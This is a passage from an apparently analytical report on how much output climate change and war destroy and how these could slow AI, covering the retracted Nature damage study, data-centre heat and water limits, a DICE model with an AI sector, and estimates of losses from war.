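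In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques of the study. In one, Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (who also co-wrote the 2015 study) found anomalies in Uzbekistan's output data for the late 1990s. Regressions give heavy weight to large swings, so erratic figures from one small economy can greatly affect the result. The original study had projected a 62% loss by 2100, about three times earlier estimates of the same kind. Leaving out Uzbekistan brought the result close to those estimates (Retraction Watch, 2025).

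Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, objected that the margin of error was too narrow. If a recession hits all the regions of a country together, a hundred regions provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. Treating them as independent makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Schötz argued that properly correcting for this would leave the results statistically insignificant, meaning the data could not rule out a loss of zero.

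The three researchers accepted most of this. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) summarises a new version in which they corrected the Uzbek data, added controls against anomalies, and allowed for correlation between regions. The central estimate of the loss fell from 19% to 17%, and the cost from $38 trillion to $32 trillion. The likely range widened to 6–31%. They maintained that the core findings held, including that damage up to mid-century exceeds the cost of cutting emissions, though by a factor of five instead of six.

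*Nature* considered the changes too extensive for a correction, and Kotz, Levermann and Wenz retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK announced in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the three would submit a new version for peer review. A year later, no journal appears to have published it.

EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken* defends the study, pointing out that the institute's own projections, from different data, have the same sign and order of magnitude. Schötz and another critic, Hopper, think problems remain. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still ignores correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. The study's researchers replied that the correlations they measured faded with distance. According to EDHEC, Hopper objects that adding up ten years of delayed effects without letting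 them fade exaggerates the total.

The closeness of the 17% and 19% estimates is only limited reassurance. Critics had shown that the original method gave a much smaller loss without the Uzbek data, so the new controls presumably did much to keep the central estimate high. The range of 6 to 31% is also compatible with most other mid-century estimates, so the study can't be used to choose between them.

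### Central banks and the OECD

Central banks had already built the study into their climate scenarios when it was retracted. The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that banks use to test their risks. In November 2024 it replaced its older damage function, which covered only changes in average temperature, with the one from Kotz, Levermann and Wenz (NGFS, 2024). Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions* reports that projected losses roughly tripled, to 15% of world GDP in 2050 at 2 °C and 30% in 2100 at 3 °C. *Understanding the economic losses from climate change*, in World Commerce Review, placed the new function in the upper range of estimates and defended the choice, arguing that risk tests need severe but plausible losses. It is reasonable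 for banks to test themselves against a bad case, but it is a mistake for forecasters to treat the 15% as an expected loss.

NGFS (2025) did not withdraw the scenarios after the retraction, but warned users to take it into account. It noted that results that did not use the disputed damage function remained valid, and promised a new method in the next edition, due at the end of 2026. It has set up an independent scientific committee. As of late October 2026, the NGFS had not yet published the new scenarios.

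The OECD's 2025 scenarios, with their median loss of about 4% in 2050, are far less pessimistic.

### Estimates for 2050 and for 2100

| Source | Loss of output around 2050 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus, standard version | 1.4% | Damage function at 2 °C |
| Barrage and Nordhaus, alternative version | 4% | Damage function at 2 °C |
| OECD, 2025 scenarios | About 4% | Median case |
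| NGFS scenarios of 2024 | 15% | Damage function from the retracted study |
| Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, revised | 17% (6 to 31%) | Regional regressions, not peer reviewed |
| Bilal and Känzig | 28% | Global temperature |

The rows measure slightly different things. DICE counts all damage since 1765, so about half of its 1.4% has already happened at today's temperature, while the last two rows count only the effect of further warming. The 17% is an average weighted by population instead of output. If countries with half the world's people and a fifth of its output lost 25% of their output, and the rest lost 9%, the population-weighted average loss would be 17%, but the world economy would lose only about 12%.

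There are more estimates for 2100. *New damage curves and multimodel analysis suggest lower optimal temperature* (van der Wijst, Bosello and Dasgupta, 2023) builds damage functions from models of physical impacts, including some that DICE treats only roughly, and finds much larger losses than earlier studies of this type.

| Source | Loss of output in 2100 | Warming |
|---|---|---|
| Barrage and Nordhaus | 4.4% | 3.6 °C |
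| Harding and colleagues | Single digits | Continued warming |
| Nath and colleagues | 8 to 13% | Unabated |
| van der Wijst and colleagues | 10 to 12% | 3 °C |
| Burke and colleagues | 23% | Unmitigated |
| NGFS scenarios of 2024 | 30% | 3 °C |
| Bilal and Känzig | 53% | 3 °C |

The studies that allow for partial recovery seem the most credible, because they fit both the weather data and what economists know about growth. If a third to two fifths of the warming between now and 2100 happens by 2050, and losses grow in proportion, the 8 to 13% loss that Nath and colleagues estimate for 2100 becomes roughly 3 to 5% at mid-century. The OECD's estimate of 4% is in the same range. At 2.5% annual growth, a loss of that size would delay the world economy by one to two years. Output would grow by 85% over 25 years without the loss, and by 76% with a 5% loss. There is perhaps a one in ten chance of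 a loss several times larger, because researchers can rule out so little.

### What the estimates leave out

Economists can't estimate the cost of tipping points from the weather of 1960 to 2010, because no major one occurred in that period. DICE includes an allowance for them of 1% of output at 3 °C of warming and less than 0.5% at 2 °C, but its smooth damage curve has no thresholds. An earlier manual for the model justified the curve with a 2008 survey by Lenton and colleagues. Nordhaus read the survey as showing that warming of less than 3 °C would trigger no critical tipping element with a time horizon under 300 years. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) disputes that reading.

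How quickly a tipping point does damage matters as much for the 2050s as how much warming triggers it. The Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets could pass a threshold within decades, but the ice would take centuries to melt, and most of the coastal flooding would come long after 2060. A collapse of the Atlantic currents that warm Europe, or a lasting failure of the Asian monsoon, could do great damage sooner. If such an event had a 5% chance of happening in time to reduce world output by 20% in the 2050s, it would raise the average loss by one percentage point, from 4% to 5%, though in most futures the event would not happen.

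Smaller omissions are easier to measure. Most projections add the same annual warming to every day of the year, although northern summers are warming faster than the annual average. *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* (Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner, November 2026) corrects for this with data from 1,659 regions. The correction lowers projected annual growth at mid-century by a further 0.05 percentage points, which makes the damage about 16% larger than the simple method estimates.

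Country regressions also miss much of the damage that crosses borders. If a drought in one exporting country raises food prices everywhere, the regression attributes the loss that countries share to the year rather than to the weather. Kopits and colleagues list supply chains, foreign investment and national security among the routes by which damage abroad could reach the United States. Migration raises output when people leave a failing farm district for a productive city, but a sudden movement across a hostile border could lower it. Studies of climate damage also generally omit social unrest, so if heat makes wars more likely, the losses from those wars would add to the damage already estimated.

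Adaptation would reduce the losses. The regressions reflect how farmers and firms responded to past hot years, but not new crops, cheap air conditioning or the relocation of factories over 30 years. However, Kahn and colleagues (2021) found that economies had become more sensitive to unusual temperatures over time.

GDP also leaves out most of the harm to health. For the United States, Kopits and colleagues put the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2030 at $10 to $65 when they count only lost GDP, and at $46 to $99 when they add deaths from heat and wildfire smoke. PIK's *Rising emissions have locked-in future climate impacts* (October 2026) presented a review by more than 70 scientists, who concluded that economic and social costs are greater than previously understood. This conclusion is compatible with modest losses of output, because GDP can grow even if many more people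 die in heatwaves.

### Who bears the losses

The hump-shaped curve implies that warming hurts hot countries, which are mostly poor, and may help some cold ones, which are mostly rich. Dell and colleagues had earlier found clear damage from heat only in poor countries, but Burke and colleagues found that rich countries respond much like poor ones at the same temperature, so wealth may offer less protection than a cool climate. Burke and colleagues project that warming will push both China and the United States past the optimum temperature, according to the World Economic Forum's *Is there an optimum temperature for the global economy?* (2015).

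The original version of the study by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, which PIK publicised in 2024, also found that the countries least responsible for climate change would lose a share of their income 60% larger than higher-income countries would. The revision widened the gap between rich and poor regions, which is why the total loss in dollars fell by more than the average percentage loss.

Companies develop advanced AI mainly in the United States and China, and finance it largely from American and Chinese profits. If the harmonised range for the United States is right, climate change will reduce American output by at most 3.4% by 2100, and by less in the 2050s. Even severe losses of output in the Sahel or South Asia would remove few of the engineers, investors and customers AI companies now depend on. Such losses would hurt far more people than a delay to AI would, and leave them with less money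 to buy whatever AI makes possible.

Even if a country's total loss is small, the damage could fall on a place that matters to AI. Taiwan is already hot, and a shortage of water or power at its chip factories could interrupt production with little effect on world GDP. None of the percentages in the tables measures that risk.

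## How do a warming climate and the growth of AI affect each other?

AI needs cool computers, electricity, advanced chips, and dry buildings, and warming threatens each of these to some degree. Warming also slows the people whose work AI might take over. AI in turn adds to emissions by using energy and enlarging the economy, but it may also help people burn less fuel and protect themselves from bad weather.

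### Heat and data centres

A data centre turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, and its operator must either remove that heat or switch the machines off. On 19 July 2022, during Britain's record heatwave, several cooling systems meant to back each other up failed together at one of Google's London data centres. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that engineers shut the building down to protect the machines and repaired the cooling in about four hours. The shutdown stopped about 35% of the virtual machines in one of the three zones into which Google divides its London sites. Engineers also spread the disruption by accidentally routing internal traffic away from all three zones instead of one. Services were running again 18 hours after the shutdown, though the last few machines took 35 hours.

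Eighteen hours is 0.2% of a year, so even if a failure like this hit every data centre once a year, it would hardly slow AI. Ordinary hot days cost more. A site may draw only so much power from the grid, and the computers have to share it with the cooling. Ren, Islam and Wierman (2026), in *Maximizing Compute Capacity in AI Data Centers*, describe this limit using a standard ratio, power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the energy the whole site uses divided by the energy its computers use. In simulations of an efficient AI data centre in Virginia and Texas that evaporates no water, the ratio averages less than 1.05 over the year but often exceeds 1.15 in the hottest hours. If the site may draw 100 megawatts, the power left for computing is

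100 / 1.05 = 95 megawatts on average, and 100 / 1.15 = 87 megawatts in the heat

The computers therefore have about 9% less power available during the worst heat, which can last 5 to 12 hours a day over several months. An operator who slows the machines for eight hours a day over four months loses about 1% of the year's computing. An operator who installs only as many machines as the site can run in the worst heat gives up about 9% of the site's potential computing for most of the year.

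The formula for converting lost output into a delay also applies to computing power. If the world's computing power doubled every year, losing 1% of it would set AI back by five days, and losing 9% by seven weeks. If it grew by only 10% a year, the 9% loss would delay AI by nearly a year. Most of this loss would occur without any further warming, since summers in Texas are already hot.

Operators can recover much of the lost capacity by evaporating water, which lowers the peak ratio by roughly 10 to 30%. One large technology company reported a fall from 1.35 to 1.10 in central Europe. But *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) finds that many American communities lack the spare water capacity to supply data centres on the hottest days, which can force operators back to dry cooling and add to the summer peak in electricity demand. Dry cooling also uses water indirectly. In the model in *Data Center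 Cooling Choices Shift Water Impacts Across the Grid* (2026), air cooling nearly halves total water use, but power stations use about a third more water to supply the extra electricity. Batteries help meet peak demand for a few hours, though Ren and colleagues point out that nights in places like Texas and Nevada may be too short and warm to recharge them for the next day.

Better hardware could reduce the problem. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes servers that accept cooling liquid at 45 °C. Heat flows from the liquid to the outside air whenever the air is cooler, so a large radiator can do most of the cooling. An NVIDIA director expects such sites to need chillers (refrigeration machines) for perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. This is a manufacturer's figure for its own product, and Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026) argues that data centres as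 a whole still need them.

Warming is gradually making older, cheaper ways of cooling data centres less useful. Christina Karamperidou of the University of Hawaiʻi and colleagues studied "free cooling", in which operators blow outside air through the building. The hours too hot or humid for free cooling have increased significantly over 45 years, above all in the tropics and the southeastern United States, and will keep increasing to mid-century, according to the University of Kansas' summary, *Rising heat, humidity threatens cheaper AI data center cooling methods*. In several regions the worst days are getting worse faster than the average day, and operators plan for the worst day. Ramachandra (2019), in *Forecasting the effect of heat stress index and climate change*, estimated that rising temperatures would add about 8% to the energy data centres use. That figure is rough and predates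 the widespread use of liquid cooling, but even if it is right, companies could afford the extra energy.

### Power grids

Heat raises demand for electricity and makes it harder to generate. One European heatwave raised electricity demand by 14% and led to outages because of cooling problems at nuclear plants, according to an analysis by the energy group Ember, reported by Scientific American. Data centres' demand for cooling power peaks at the same time.

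Some data centre operators agree to cut their demand when the grid is short of power, in return for a faster connection. These shortages typically total a few hours a year, and operators can get through them by using batteries or backup generators, or by postponing work that isn't urgent. A longer shortage requires more power stations and transmission lines, which take years to build however much a company offers to pay. Hot summers are therefore more likely to delay the opening of new data centres than to stop existing ones.

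### Water for chip factories

Taiwan usually gets plenty of rain, much of it from typhoons. In 2020 no typhoon made landfall, and the island had its worst drought in 56 years. MSCI's *How Climate Change Affected Thirsty Chipmakers* reports that rainfall from June 2020 to mid-May 2021 was about a third of the annual average, and that the 12 main reservoirs serving chipmakers fell to 5.4% of capacity. Chip factories need large amounts of very pure water. KrASIA's *Taiwan's chip industry under threat as drought turns critical* reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes most of the world's advanced chips, needs 156,000 tonnes a day.

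During Taiwan's drought, the government told chipmakers to cut their water use by up to 15%. It cut off irrigation to more than 74,000 hectares of rice, about a quarter of the planted area, and the second crop failed (Interconnected Risks' *Taiwan drought* gives both figures). The Bangkok Post reported that the science parks that house most of the chip factories were exempt from water stoppages, though the American chipmaker Micron said that finding other water would raise its costs. TSMC trucked in water. From February to May, it repeatedly said that production had not suffered, according to Barrett (2021), *Taiwan’s drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*.

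The drought thus reduced Taiwan's output without visibly delaying AI. But trucks could replace only a small share of TSMC's water. Replacing 15% would take almost 1,200 loads a day with trucks that carry 20 tonnes, and replacing all of it would take nearly 8,000. If the drought had continued, the government would have had to ration water to chip factories as well as farms.

Companies and governments can solve this problem if they spend the money before the drought. If desalinated seawater cost two dollars a tonne, supplying all 156,000 tonnes a day would cost about $114 million a year, a small sum for a company with yearly sales in the tens of billions. Recycling waste water and clearing silt from reservoirs would also help. None of these projects can be finished in the few months it takes a reservoir to empty after the typhoons fail to arrive.

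### Storms and floods

The climate analytics firm First Street examined 97 data-centre markets and found that 79% of their capacity faces elevated risk from hazards such as floods, high winds and wildfires. The News International's *Europe's heatwave puts AI data centres under pressure* (2026) reports this study and also notes that severe weather has been the largest cause of loss over three years among the US data centres under construction that Zurich insures.

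A different method gives a much smaller number. XDI's *2026 Global Analysis of Planned Data Centres for Physical Climate Risk* (2026) covers 2,595 planned data centres, and Carrier Management (2026) reports that a little over 150 of them, or 6%, would stand on high-risk sites. The two studies probably differ mainly in what they count as high risk, since a region can have frequent floods while most of its buildings stay dry. If storms and floods knocked out a tenth of the sites XDI rates high-risk in one year, the world would lose about 0.6% of its planned data centres.

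Factories are a bigger worry, because a few of them can supply the whole world. In 2011, floods in Thailand closed factories that made a large share of the world's hard disks, and disks were scarce and expensive for months. A typhoon that damaged several advanced chip factories could harm AI more than the loss of many data centres.

Companies usually expect a data centre to run for 20 to 30 years, according to The Star's *The hidden threat to the AI boom no one is talking about* (2026), so many that open now will still be in use around 2050. Owners can raise the floors, build flood walls or choose another site, and they have the money to do so. The largest operators committed at least $750 billion to data centres in the first half of 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Warming also seems to add only modestly to some existing risks. For example, S&P Global expects data centres' exposure to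 water stress to rise slightly by the 2050s.

### Heat and human workers

Until machines do most of the work, heat also slows the economy by reducing how much workers produce. *The Impact of Temperature on Productivity and Labor Supply* (Somanathan et al., 2021) combined worker records from selected Indian firms with data on factories across the country. On hot days, workers produced less and stayed at home more often. A factory's annual output fell by about 2% for each extra degree, enough to account for the losses found in country-level regressions. Climate control greatly reduced the loss of productivity on the job.

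Estimates of damage to whole economies already include this loss, so it shouldn't be added to them. Air conditioning can protect a weaver or an office worker but not someone laying bricks or harvesting rice, so spending money on cooling solves only part of the problem. Employers might also respond by replacing people with machines. If AI and robots took over most work, output would depend less on how well people bear the heat and more on keeping the machines cool, which seems fairly cheap judging by the data-centre figures.

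### A model that joins AI and the climate

We can infer little from estimates for single sites about the whole economy or about AI's effect on the climate. To study both, the economists Ye, Tol and Wang added an AI sector to the DICE-2023 model in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. In their model, AI affects the economy through four channels.

The AI sector combines its own capital, such as data centres, with 0.3% of the workforce to produce AI output, written y. This raises total output, before climate damage, in two ways:

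Y = A(y) × K^γ(y) × L^(1−γ(y))

More AI output makes total factor productivity (A) grow faster, though each further gain takes more AI because new ideas become harder to find. More AI output also raises γ, the weight of capital in production, which is how the model represents automation. This weight starts at 0.30 and can rise to 0.34 if AI is modest or 0.40 if it is revolutionary.

Emissions depend on capital:

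emissions = (1 − s) × (a × K + b × K_AI)

Here K_AI is AI capital, and a and b are the emissions per dollar of ordinary and AI capital. b is larger than a because data centres use so much energy, but both fall over time. The term s, which is at most 10%, is the share of emissions that people avoid by using AI, for example to run power grids or buildings more efficiently.

Finally, AI could reduce climate damage by helping people adapt, for example through better flood warnings. Ye, Tol and Wang assume that unlimited AI would halve the damage in sectors such as farming and health but would not reduce it in others, such as tourism. This would reduce the loss at 3 °C of warming from 3.1% of output to 1.8%. They assume that half of this benefit arrives by 2050, which would cut damage by about a fifth, from 1.4% of output to 1.1% at 2 °C of warming. They did not base the halving on measurements,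 and they acknowledge that evidence on AI's value for adaptation is lacking.

The model covers two cases. In the modest one, AI raises growth about as much as computers and the internet did, while in the other it has the effect of an industrial revolution. Both cases assume weak climate policy, with a carbon price that rises from $6 a tonne in 2020 to only about $13 in 2050.

| | No added AI | Modest AI | Industrial-revolution AI |
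|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of income per person in 2100 | 1.8% | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Added emissions from a larger economy in 2100, billion tonnes | – | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added emissions from computing in 2100, billion tonnes | – | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Emissions avoided by using AI in 2100, billion tonnes | – | 8.3 | 12.3 |
| Total emissions in 2100, billion tonnes | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Extra warming by 2100 | – | 0.1 °C | 0.8 °C |
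| Share of AI's benefits that climate costs cancel | – | 21% | 27% |

AI adds more emissions than it saves in both the modest and the revolutionary case. Ye, Tol and Wang measure the climate costs by comparing each case with a hypothetical one where AI brings the same benefits without the extra warming. They express the difference as a permanent change in consumption. Modest AI is worth 7.6% of consumption, less 1.6% for its climate costs, and revolutionary AI is worth 87%, less 23%. People are still better off with AI in both cases. Much of the cost comes after 2100, when warming in the revolutionary case eventually reaches 6.9 °C.

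### What warming does to AI investment

In the modest case, climate damage lowers the share of output invested in AI in 2050 from 2.08% to 1.96%, making AI investment about 6% smaller. If AI capital were also 6% smaller and grew at its average pace in the model between 2020 and 2050, the loss would delay it by only around half a year. The more credible estimates of climate damage imply a longer delay to the world economy by 2050, of one to two years.

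The effect is larger at the end of the century, when the world is hotter. With weak climate policy, the share in 2100 is 3.3% for modest AI and 5.1% for revolutionary AI. If policy holds warming to 2 °C, the shares are 3.7% and 12.7%.

In the model, cutting emissions raises investment in AI, even though AI pollutes, because AI capital pays off through later output and warming reduces that output. The cuts cost little compared with this benefit. Under the best policy, the world in 2050 spends 16 cents on cutting emissions for every dollar it invests in modest AI, and 3 cents for every dollar in revolutionary AI. However, the model doesn't include delays in getting clean power. A company that wants electricity next year may find a gas turbine easier to get than a wind farm and a new transmission line, so a strict emissions limit could delay it.

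### How far to trust the model

The result depends largely on the damage function. When Ye, Tol and Wang replace the standard function with two others from a recent meta-analysis, the climate costs of modest AI range from trivial to larger than its benefits.

| Effect of warming | Modest AI: benefits cancelled | Industrial-revolution AI: benefits cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers output by 2.1% at 3 °C | 5% | 25% |
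| Lowers output by 3.1% at 3 °C (standard) | 21% | 27% |
| Lowers the growth rate | 106% | 45% |

The last row assumes a growth effect, which the evidence makes less likely than a level effect. Under that assumption, modest AI would leave people slightly worse off unless governments cut emissions. An optimal carbon tax would reduce the cancelled share from 106% to 8%. The figure of "a fifth" therefore depends heavily on the old dispute over level and growth effects, and on the assumption that climate policy is weak.

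In the model, a single planner chooses investment to get the best outcome for everyone, now and later. The planner invests less in AI partly because AI causes warming. Real companies worry about rivals and do not pay for most of the harm their emissions cause, so they would cut investment only if warming reduced their own profits. The 6% reduction may therefore be too large as a prediction. But the model treats climate damage as a smooth loss of output and leaves out droughts at chip factories and overheated data centres, which could also hold AI back.

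Even in the revolutionary case, income per person grows 4.1% a year and takes 17 years to double, which is slow by the standards of people who expect transformative AI. In the model, AI is also much better at raising output than at cutting emissions. It can more than double the economy's growth rate, but it can never cut emissions by more than 10%, and the rest of the fall in emissions per dollar follows a fixed schedule. An AI capable of starting an industrial revolution would presumably also improve batteries, solar panels and nuclear reactors.

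Ye, Tol and Wang calculated that modest AI would have to cut the economy's emissions per dollar by about 28% to cancel its own emissions, and revolutionary AI by 90%. The larger cut is comparable to moving the world from Pakistan's emissions per dollar to Sweden's. Sweden, which taxes carbon heavily, took 26 years to make a cut that size. Ye, Tol and Wang consider the 90% cut unrealistic, though Sweden had no advanced AI to help it.

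### Could AI lower emissions instead?

Stern and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, give the most optimistic of the economy-wide estimates that Ye, Tol and Wang review. They estimate that AI could cut yearly emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes by 2035, or 14 to 24% of emissions in the sectors they cover. The savings would come from running complex systems better, speeding up discoveries and changing people's behaviour. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gives a more cautious estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, which excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring about.

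Either figure is larger than the emissions from the computers themselves. At the top of the IEA's projected range for 2030, data centres would use about 1,250 terawatt-hours of electricity. If each unit of electricity produced as much carbon dioxide as in 2020, they would emit just under 0.6 billion tonnes a year, less than half of the IEA's estimate of the savings. AI could therefore plausibly soon prevent more emissions than it causes, but the savings depend on companies and households using it for this purpose, and many may not.

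Ye, Tol and Wang assume savings of 3 billion tonnes in 2035, about midway between the two estimates, but they reach the opposite conclusion because they also count the extra emissions from an economy that AI has made larger. The optimistic studies leave these out. When output grows by 4% a year, total emissions fall only if emissions per dollar of output fall by more than about 4% a year. Across the whole economy, emissions per dollar have recently fallen by about 1.8% a year. The IEA expects a fall of 3.6% a year in the power sector between 2025 and 2027, so the required pace is conceivable, but the rest of the economy would have to match that rate and then exceed it.

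Whether AI raises or lowers emissions makes little difference for the 2050s, because temperature depends on all the carbon dioxide that has built up over time. If AI raised or lowered emissions by 5 billion tonnes a year from 2030 to 2055, the total change would be 125 billion tonnes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so AI would have changed the temperature by about 0.06 °C. At around 2 °C of warming, the DICE damage function puts the effect of that change at less than 0.1% of world output.

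## How much output does war destroy, and how long does the loss last?

A war of average severity lowers output by almost 10% in the country where the fighting takes place, about twice the percentage loss that warming is likely to cause in world output at mid-century. Most of that loss comes within four years. Whether any of it remains in the 2050s depends on when the war happens and how well the country recovers. Some studies find that output recovers fully after about 12 years, while others find no recovery after a decade.

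### The average war since 1870

*The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) studies wars between 1870 and 2023 using economic data from 60 countries, which today produce about 90% of world output. It sorts countries into three groups: war sites, which have fighting on their own territory; belligerents, which fight only elsewhere; and third countries, which stay out. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, for example, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Israel were war sites and the United States was a belligerent. The researchers identified the sites of wars between states by mapping 1,737 battles.

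They measure a war's severity by its casualties (dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a share of the war site's earlier population. For each year h after the outbreak they then estimate a separate equation:

output in year h − output before the war = φ_h × severity + other terms

The other terms account for the country's usual growth and its growth in the four years before the war. Plotting φ_h year by year shows how the loss changes over time. The results below are for a war with casualties equal to 2% of the population, roughly the average.

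| At the war site | Change from prewar trend | Years after outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Almost −10% | 4 |
| Output | −5% | 8 |
| Consumer prices | +20% | 6 |
| Share prices | −20% | 6 |
| Capital stock | More than −4% | 8 |

Output takes about 12 years to return to its trend, although the average war lasts only three. Over those 12 years, the country loses more than half a year's output in total. If such a war began in 2035, output would be close to its trend again by 2050.

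The average war is much worse than the typical one because a few very deadly wars pull up the average. Median casualties are only 0.15% of the population. The equation makes the loss proportional to casualties, so it implies that the median war reduces output by less than 1%, which is probably too low. Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), studied conflicts since the Second World War without weighting them by casualties. Output fell by about 3% at the outset and 7% within five years, and even minor conflicts caused clear losses.

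### Does war cause the loss?

A failing economy can also cause a war. In Federle and colleagues' data, growth slows and inflation rises before civil and colonial wars, so part of the later slump might have come anyway. Wars between states show no such pattern. The researchers also read histories of each interstate war and listed the reasons for it. Nationalism was the most common, followed by shifts in power between states. They excluded the six wars in which a short-term economic problem mattered. One was the Falklands War of 1982, which Argentina's military government began after failing to carry out economic reforms.

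For the remaining interstate wars, growth and inflation over the previous four years did not help predict which countries would become war sites, and the estimated losses were almost the same as in the full sample. This is good evidence that war itself does the damage, at least in wars between states. The estimates could still be too low if countries attack neighbours they expect to grow strong, because those neighbours would have done better than their past trend without the war.

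### Why earlier versions gave 30% and 20%

Many people still quote higher figures from working papers with the same title. Federle and colleagues put the loss at the war site at 30% in their February and June 2024 versions, then lowered it to 20% in September. The Centre for Economic Policy Research has used the same discussion paper number for versions with both estimates, so a citation of that paper may refer to either.

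| Version | Wars covered | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Interstate wars with over 10,000 casualties at the war site | 30% |
| September 2024 | All interstate wars, each counted equally | 20% |
| March 2026 | All wars, scaled to casualties of 2% of the population | Almost 10% |

The 2026 article does not explain why its estimate is 10% when the September version had 20%, but severity seems to account for much of the difference. The 10% estimate is for casualties of 2% of the population, while casualties in interstate wars average 3.5%. Scaling the estimate up in proportion gives 17.5%, close to the September figure.

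The 2026 figure is the best one for a war of average severity, because it rests on the widest sample and appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. It is probably too low for a long war between great powers on their own territory, for which 30% is a better guide. If countries with a fifth of world output became war sites, a 10% loss in each would directly lower world output by 2%, and a 30% loss would lower it by 6%. Severe wars may also do longer-lasting damage. In the September 2024 version, Federle and colleagues found that war sites had not fully recovered after 16 years.

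### How war lowers output

Destroyed buildings and machines explain surprisingly little of the loss. Five years after the start of a major conflict, Balima and colleagues find about 4% less capital and 3% fewer people in work. With capital's weight in production at 0.33, growth accounting gives

(0.33 × 4) + (0.67 × 3) = 3.3%

which is less than half of the 7% fall in output. The rest must come from lower total factor productivity (TFP). A broken bridge or power line can idle a factory that no bomb has touched. Schools close, and experienced workers flee or join the army. Federle and colleagues also find a sharp fall in TFP, though they have data on capital and TFP for only 40 war sites, compared with 206 for output.

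Exports and imports at the war site also each fall by about 3% of prewar GDP. Military spending rises by up to 2.5% of GDP, and because GDP includes shells and soldiers' pay, civilians lose more than the fall in output. If output falls by 10% and military spending rises by 2.5% of prewar GDP, the amount left for everything else falls by 12.5% of prewar GDP.

Investors also put off projects they fear a war could ruin. In *The Economic Consequences of War* (2025), which covers 115 conflicts over 75 years, Benmelech and Monteiro find that investment collapses as domestic credit becomes scarce. Governments print money to cover their deficits, and prices rise by nearly 50%, which makes imported machinery more expensive.

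Disruption can cause much of the output loss in a war, as it did in Ukraine. According to Balima and colleagues, Ukraine's output fell by more than a third in the second quarter of 2022, after the Russian invasion, then grew by 19% over the following year as the front stabilised and firms adapted. That still left output about a fifth below its prewar level.

### Losses in other countries

Countries that fight only abroad do not lose output on average, probably because military spending makes up for lost trade. The American and British economies grew during both world wars. TFP in such countries even rises slightly, though the increase could be chance. (Wartime invention might contribute to it.)

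Third countries lose output if they trade heavily with the war site. Federle and colleagues find that output falls by 2% in a country whose imports from the war site were worth 3% of GDP before the war. Countries without such trade are hardly affected. Share prices fall further in countries that border the war site, presumably because investors fear that the fighting will spread. Balima and colleagues find smaller output losses, of 1% or less in the first two years, which fade as firms find new suppliers.

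These estimates measure trade by its value. They could therefore badly understate how much losing Taiwan's advanced chips would affect AI, because the chips cost little compared with the GDP of the countries that buy them.

### Why some countries recover quickly

American bombing destroyed large parts of Japan's cities in 1945. Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002) showed that the destruction had no lasting effect on the cities' relative sizes. Their populations returned to their prewar trends in about two decades, as Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* notes. Davis and Weinstein's later study of 114 cities, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, found that a city typically also regained its share of Japanese manufacturing.

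This is evidence about where people and factories go, and it doesn't prove that Japan as a whole avoided a loss. The cities' relative sizes could have recovered even if every city had become 10% poorer. But national output also recovered quickly. West Germany passed its prewar output around 1950 and Japan by the mid-1950s, and both then grew exceptionally fast for years.

A simple version of the neoclassical growth model shows why this is possible. Each year the capital stock changes by

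new investment − wear = s × Y − δ × K

where s is the share of output that people invest and δ is the share of capital that wears out. Suppose one country loses 30% of its capital, while another keeps its capital but loses 11% of its TFP because its courts, firms and schools work worse. Output falls by 11% in both. If wear is 5% a year, labour and technology together add 2% a year to growth, and people invest a constant share of output, the losses develop as follows:

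| Years after the loss | Output lost, 30% less capital | Output lost, 11% lower TFP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 11% |
| 5 | 9% | 12% |
| 15 | 5% | 14% |
| 30 | 3% | 15% |

In the first country, an extra machine earns 27% more than before the war. The capital stock and its yearly wear both fall by 30%, but investment falls by only 11%, so the stock grows back. In the second country, an extra machine earns 11% less, and investment no longer covers upkeep of the old stock.

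West Germany and Japan rebuilt faster than the first country in the table. They invested more, received American aid, and had kept most of their engineers and managers. West German industry had more plant and machinery in 1945 than in 1936, because wartime investment had exceeded the bomb damage. It mainly needed transport, coal and a sound currency, and restoring these took much less time than building an industry would have.

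Skills come back more slowly. A child who misses several years of school may earn less for a whole career, and replacing an engineer who is killed takes decades. Institutions such as honest courts can take even longer, since investors can't buy them as they buy machines. Federle and colleagues find that the average war is followed by lasting declines in judicial independence, electoral fairness and media freedom. Yet output returns to trend in about 12 years, so much of the fall in TFP must come from disruption that ends with the war.

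### Civil war and the conflict trap

Losses from civil war seem to last longer. Benmelech and Monteiro find that real GDP falls by 13% on average in the conflicts they study, with no recovery even after a decade, and that civil wars do more damage than wars between states. Balima and colleagues also find that losses persist after ten years. Both studies cover only the period since the Second World War, when most conflicts have been civil wars, many of them in poor countries. This may be why they find less recovery than Federle and colleagues.

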